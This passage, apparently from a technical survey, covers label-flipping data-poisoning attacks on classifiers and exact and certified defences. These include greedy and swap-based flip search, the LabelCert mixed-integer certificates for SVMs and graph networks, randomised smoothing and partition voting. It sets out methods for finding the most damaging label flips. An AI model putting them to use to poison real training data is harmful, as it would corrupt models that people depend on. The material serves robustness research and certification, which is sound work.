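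Keeping several partial sets delays the choice between flips with similar scores. In each round, the attacker tries adding each remaining flip to each set and keeps the highest-scoring results. These tend to share most of their flips, though, so the sets often become nearly identical. A flip that does no damage by itself will still drop out early unless few candidates score higher.

The attacker can add variety by restarting the search from a random first flip or a random set of 20, then improving the set with swaps. If two particular labels must change together, a random set of 20 among 100 contains both only 3.8% of the time. It takes 77 such sets to have a 95% chance that at least one contains the pair, and later swaps may still remove it. In the defence by Bal and colleagues, a simulated attacker flips labels drawn at random from the highest-ranked ones, partly to avoid settling in a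 local optimum.

A single pass of swaps takes the least computation of these repairs and is a sensible one to try first. The attacker can also start the swaps from ALFA's flip set, which usually takes about ten training runs to find. The attacker then judges each swap by the validation loss after retraining, so the search can correct some of the errors caused by ALFA's changed objective.

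## Exact optimisation and certificates as a check on greedy

Swaps, restarts and searches over pairs can improve a greedy flip set, but they can't prove that no more damaging set exists. That requires either a certificate, which proves a limit on the damage any flip set within the budget can do, or exact optimisation, which finds the most damaging set and proves that no other set does more.

### Lower and upper bounds on the damage

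The damage from any flip set an attacker finds is a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the attack is optimal.

In the three-bin example, greedy flipping with two flips causes 4 errors on 14 validation points, so the classifier seems to keep 71% accuracy under attack. The worst pair of flips reduces its accuracy to 29%. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and a defence can seem to work when it only makes the greedy search fail.

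An incomplete certificate may overestimate how many predictions an attacker can change, whereas greedy search may underestimate it. For example, a proof that at most 14 of the 14 predictions can change is correct but gives no information. An exact certificate gives the true limit, while an incomplete one may be too high by an unknown amount.

### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

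Sabanayagam and colleagues compute exact certificates for kernel SVMs with no constant term. Their method, LabelCert, turns the bilevel problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

The first step removes the inner training problem. Training this SVM means choosing a weight α_i between 0 and C for each example. Let ỹ_i be the labels after the attack and Q_ij the similarity between examples i and j. The score of training example i, counted as positive when the SVM agrees with the label, is

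$$f_i=\tilde y_i\sum_j \tilde y_j\,\alpha_j\,Q_{ij}.$$

The training problem is convex, so the weights are optimal exactly when they satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For this SVM, the conditions amount to three rules:

- If f_i is above 1, then α_i = 0.
- If f_i is below 1, then α_i = C.
- If f_i equals 1, then α_i can be anything from 0 to C.

With these rules as constraints, a solver can search over the labels and the weights together, without any training runs.

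The second step removes the products of labels and weights, which aren't linear. Since a label can only be +1 or −1, a few linear inequalities determine the product z_i = ỹ_iα_i exactly:

$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad |z_i-C\tilde y_i|\le C-\alpha_i.$$

Each absolute value stands for two linear inequalities. Together, the inequalities force z_i = α_i when ỹ_i = 1 and z_i = −α_i when ỹ_i = −1. The same method linearises the products ỹ_i z_j. It would not work for an attacker who alters features by small amounts, because the product of two continuous variables has no exact linear form.

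The last step encodes the "if" in each rule with binary variables that switch constraints on and off. This requires a constant large enough that the constraints never exclude a valid solution. Such constants are often hard to find in bilevel problems, but here C Σ_j|Q_ij| − 1 is enough for the first rule. If that number is zero or negative for every example, no score can exceed 1, so this is the small-C case, where sorting finds the fewest flips.

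With m labels, the program has 3m binary variables and m² products of the form ỹ_i z_j. That is 60 variables and 400 products for 20 labels, but 150,000 variables and 2.5 billion products for 50,000 labels.

### How the solver proves that nothing is worse

Solvers for these programs use branch and bound. They let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which gives an easier problem whose optimum is at least as high as the original problem's. Then they pick a variable with a fractional value, split the problem into one branch for each whole value it could take, and solve the easier problem again in each branch.

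The knapsack version of the three-bin example shows this with a budget of one flip. If a bin can be partly changed, the best use of the flip is to change half of bin A, which causes 5 errors, so no real attack can cause more than 5. The solver then branches on whether to change A. Changing it completely takes two flips, which is over budget. Leaving it unchanged allows at most 2 errors, from B or C, so the optimum is 2.

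On larger problems, the solver discards any branch whose bound is no better than the best complete attack found so far, which can rule out a huge number of flip sets at once. The running time can still grow exponentially. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns its best attack and an upper bound, so the user knows the gap between them.

### Why results for single test points don't add up

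LabelCert comes in two forms. The first takes one test point and finds the flip set that pushes its score furthest toward the other class. If the score keeps its sign, the prediction is safe. The second, a collective certificate, adds a binary variable for each test point, equal to 1 if its prediction changes, and finds the single flip set that changes the most predictions.

Adding up the results of the first form gives a valid upper bound on overall damage, but it can be far too high. With two flips in the three-bin example, the attacker can change any one of the 14 predictions, since a point in A takes two flips and a point in B or C takes one. The sum is therefore 14. But changing A uses both flips, and no pair of flips changes more than 10 predictions. The bound is too high because each single-point result may depend on a different set of flips, while the learner trains on only one set.

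This is why the citation network described at the start had no safe predictions when the attacker could choose a separate set of four flips for each node, although any single set of four flips left more than 40% of predictions unchanged. The collective results for a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph model, show how the share of unchanged predictions varies with the budget. Both data sets have 20 training labels, and each figure is averaged over five random seeds, with 50 test nodes per seed.

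| Labels flipped | Cora-MLb, a citation network | Polblogs, links between political blogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

On Polblogs, the third to sixth flips achieve almost nothing. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other data sets and with other models, and say that the cause is unclear. One explanation that fits these numbers is that a few flips may be enough to push every prediction into one class, which changes roughly half of them when the classes are balanced. Changing the rest would mean reversing the classifier, which would take many more flips.

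The certificate counts all changed predictions, including wrong ones that become right, so it gives only an upper bound on the increase in error. If 43.6% of predictions stay the same, the error can rise by at most 56.4 percentage points.

A certificate is exact only for a particular choice of training and test nodes. With two flips on Cora-MLb, the graph model APPNP ranked as most robust when the attacker could choose different flips for each test node, while SGC ranked as most robust when the attacker had to use the same flips for all of them (the collective setting). Sabanayagam and colleagues take this as a reason to compute both certificates. But the two models' collective results differ by only 0.8 points, with standard deviations of around 10 points, so five seeds are too few to tell which is more robust.

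### Running times and exhaustive search

Each single-point certificate on the two-class citation networks took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Collective certificates on Cora-MLb took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases.

Enumerating every attack is feasible for the smallest problems in Sabanayagam and colleagues' paper, although they say it is infeasible beyond one or two flips. Twenty binary labels have 2²⁰ possible settings, about a million. At a thousand SVMs per second, a modest rate for 20 training examples, trying them all would take about 17 minutes and give the exact answer for every budget. There are only 6,196 ways to flip up to four labels, and trying those would take about six seconds.

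LabelCert becomes worthwhile on slightly larger problems. The researchers also ran it on artificial graphs with 40 labels, where trying all of the roughly one trillion possible settings would take 35 years at the same rate. On Citeseer, a citation network with six classes and 120 training labels, there are about 57 trillion ways to change six labels, and the exact single-point certificate took one to 30 minutes.

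On Citeseer, the GCN classified 66% of the nodes correctly without an attack, but only 10.7% were both correct and safe from a single label flip that the attacker could choose separately for each node. For SGC, the corresponding figures were 65.3% and 35.3%.

The exact method was too slow for Cora-ML, which has seven classes. A relaxed version lets the attacker choose different flips for each of the one-vs-rest SVMs, which no real attacker could do. It took about 20 minutes per node, and up to six hours in rare cases. On Citeseer, its results were never more than 0.6 points below the exact ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put LabelCert's practical limit at a few hundred training points.

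### Encoding every step of training

LabelCert certifies the classifier that training would produce if it reached its optimum. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead encode every step of gradient descent, the attacker's choices and the trained model's predictions as constraints in a mixed-integer program. Solving it gives the worst attack on that training run and proves that no other attack within the budget does more damage.

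This method applies to a real, finite model and covers changes to features as well as labels. But each training step adds variables to the program, and the weights multiply other variables. These products make some constraints quadratic, which are harder to solve than linear ones. Sosnin and colleagues report exact certificates only for small linear models. The guarantee also holds only for one random seed, because it assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples.

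Other methods scale further by keeping only a range for each weight after every training step. Each range must include every value an attacker could cause, so the ranges tend to widen as training goes on, until they rule out very little.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach is to replace the classifier with one that is easier to certify. A classifier built by randomised smoothing predicts the class that would win the most votes among models trained on many copies of the data, where each label in each copy is flipped at random with probability q. A few deliberate flips hardly change the distribution of these noisy label sets, so they can't overturn a large majority.

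If the winning class has a share p of the votes, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* proves that the prediction survives any r flips with

$$r\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

With q = 0.3, a 99% majority certifies only four flips. Certifying 31 flips requires a majority within about two parts in ten billion of 100%. Nobody could confirm such a majority by running the training and counting votes, so the method uses least squares, where the prediction is linear in the labels, and calculates a bound on the vote share directly.

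On the Dogfish images, the smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Without an attack, smoothing lowers accuracy, for example from 99.1% to 94.5% on images of 1s and 7s.

The greedy attack targets the ordinary classifier and the certificate applies to the smoothed one, so these figures don't bound the same worst case. The certificate therefore doesn't show how close the attack came to the optimum.

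### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi's 2021 method also certifies a modified classifier. The defender divides the training data into disjoint parts without looking at the labels, trains one model on each part, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each flip affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so 200 label flips can at most produce a tie. If ties go to the original winner, the prediction is safe from 200 flips. This calculation assumes that one flip can change any model's vote. Under that assumption, a prediction by ten models could never be certified against more than five flips, so strong guarantees seemed to require splitting the training data into many small parts.

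Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace that assumption with the number of flips needed to change each model's vote. Suppose five models vote four to one, and changing the four winning votes would take 12, 15, 20 and 31 flips. The original method certifies the prediction against one flip, since changing one vote leaves the result at three to two. But the attacker has to change two votes, which takes at least 12 + 15 = 27 flips, so the prediction is safe against up to 26.

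With more than two classes, the attacker may need fewer flips to move a vote to a third class, although that narrows the gap by only one vote. Choosing which votes to change is then a knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves quickly because the vote counts are small.

### Results on image data

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested infinitely wide networks, which they represented by kernel regression or by SVMs with a small C. On CIFAR-10, using kernel regression with a strong penalty, the median number of certified flips was 219 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000, which they report as a 26.5% improvement for the smaller number of parts. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

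The median covers only correctly classified test images, so it doesn't account for the errors a model makes without an attack. The advantage of few parts also depends on the penalty. With a weak penalty on CIFAR-10, each model was easy to change, and the certified number rose almost in proportion to the number of parts.

Splitting the data can reduce certified robustness. On images of 1s and 7s, a single kernel regression trained on all the data kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's was zero. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM with a small C had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi certified nothing beyond 500 flips in their evaluation.

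All of these are single-point certificates, so the attacker may choose a different set of 1,000 flips for each test image. A single set used against all the images might do much less damage overall than the certificates allow for. A collective certificate on this scale would have to account for thousands of test images at once.

The guarantees also hold fully only for infinitely wide networks. Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out the constants in the bound for finite networks, so a defender can't calculate how far off the certificate is for a given network. The CIFAR-10 models used image features that another network had learned without labels. If the learner adjusted those features using the poisoned labels, the certificate would no longer hold.

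For an ensemble of finite-width linear networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use the method that tracks ranges of weights. Counting the flips each model takes still improved the vote's certificate. But for single models on CIFAR-10, the range method gave much weaker guarantees than the exact method gave for an infinitely wide network of similar structure.

### Greedy flips next to a certificate

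Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compare greedy flips with a certificate on the same model, which is rare. For each vote, they need the fewest flips that make a model predict a particular class. Finding this number is NP-hard, and they bound it from above and below.

The certificate counts the flips needed for the target class to overtake the original winner, ignoring the other classes, which gives a lower bound on the minimum number of flips needed for the target to win. The greedy attack repeatedly flips the label that most narrows the gap between the target and whichever class is currently ahead, recalculating after every flip, until the target wins. The number of flips it uses is an upper bound on that minimum.

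In the plots for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the choice of bound made little difference to the ensemble's certified robustness. Greedy flipping must therefore have been close to optimal where it affected the median, though larger gaps on individual images wouldn't necessarily show up in the median.

This is good evidence for greedy search, but in a favourable setting. Each flip changes the class scores by a fixed amount, the attacker targets one test point, and the search measures progress by the gap in scores instead of by errors. Flips can interact only through changes in the order of the classes. By contrast, Paudice and colleagues attack a classifier whose response to a flip depends on the other flips, and they score the result over 100 validation points.

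Nobody seems to have published the same check for greedy flipping with retraining, although a small version would be easy to run. With 20 labels and four flips, greedy flipping takes 74 training runs and exhaustive search takes 6,196. With 30 labels and six flips, greedy flipping takes 165 and exhaustive search about 768,000. Repeating this on many random samples from a data set would show how often greedy search misses the best set of flips and how much less damage its choice does.

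The gap on 30 labels might not hold for the 100 labels in the 2018 experiments. LabelCert also works with a linear kernel, so it could certify a classifier much like the one in those experiments. With 100 training labels and 100 validation points, the collective version would have 400 binary variables, compared with 110 for the Cora-MLb problems that took hours. The solver might not finish, but its upper bound when it stopped would still limit how much damage the greedy attack could have missed.
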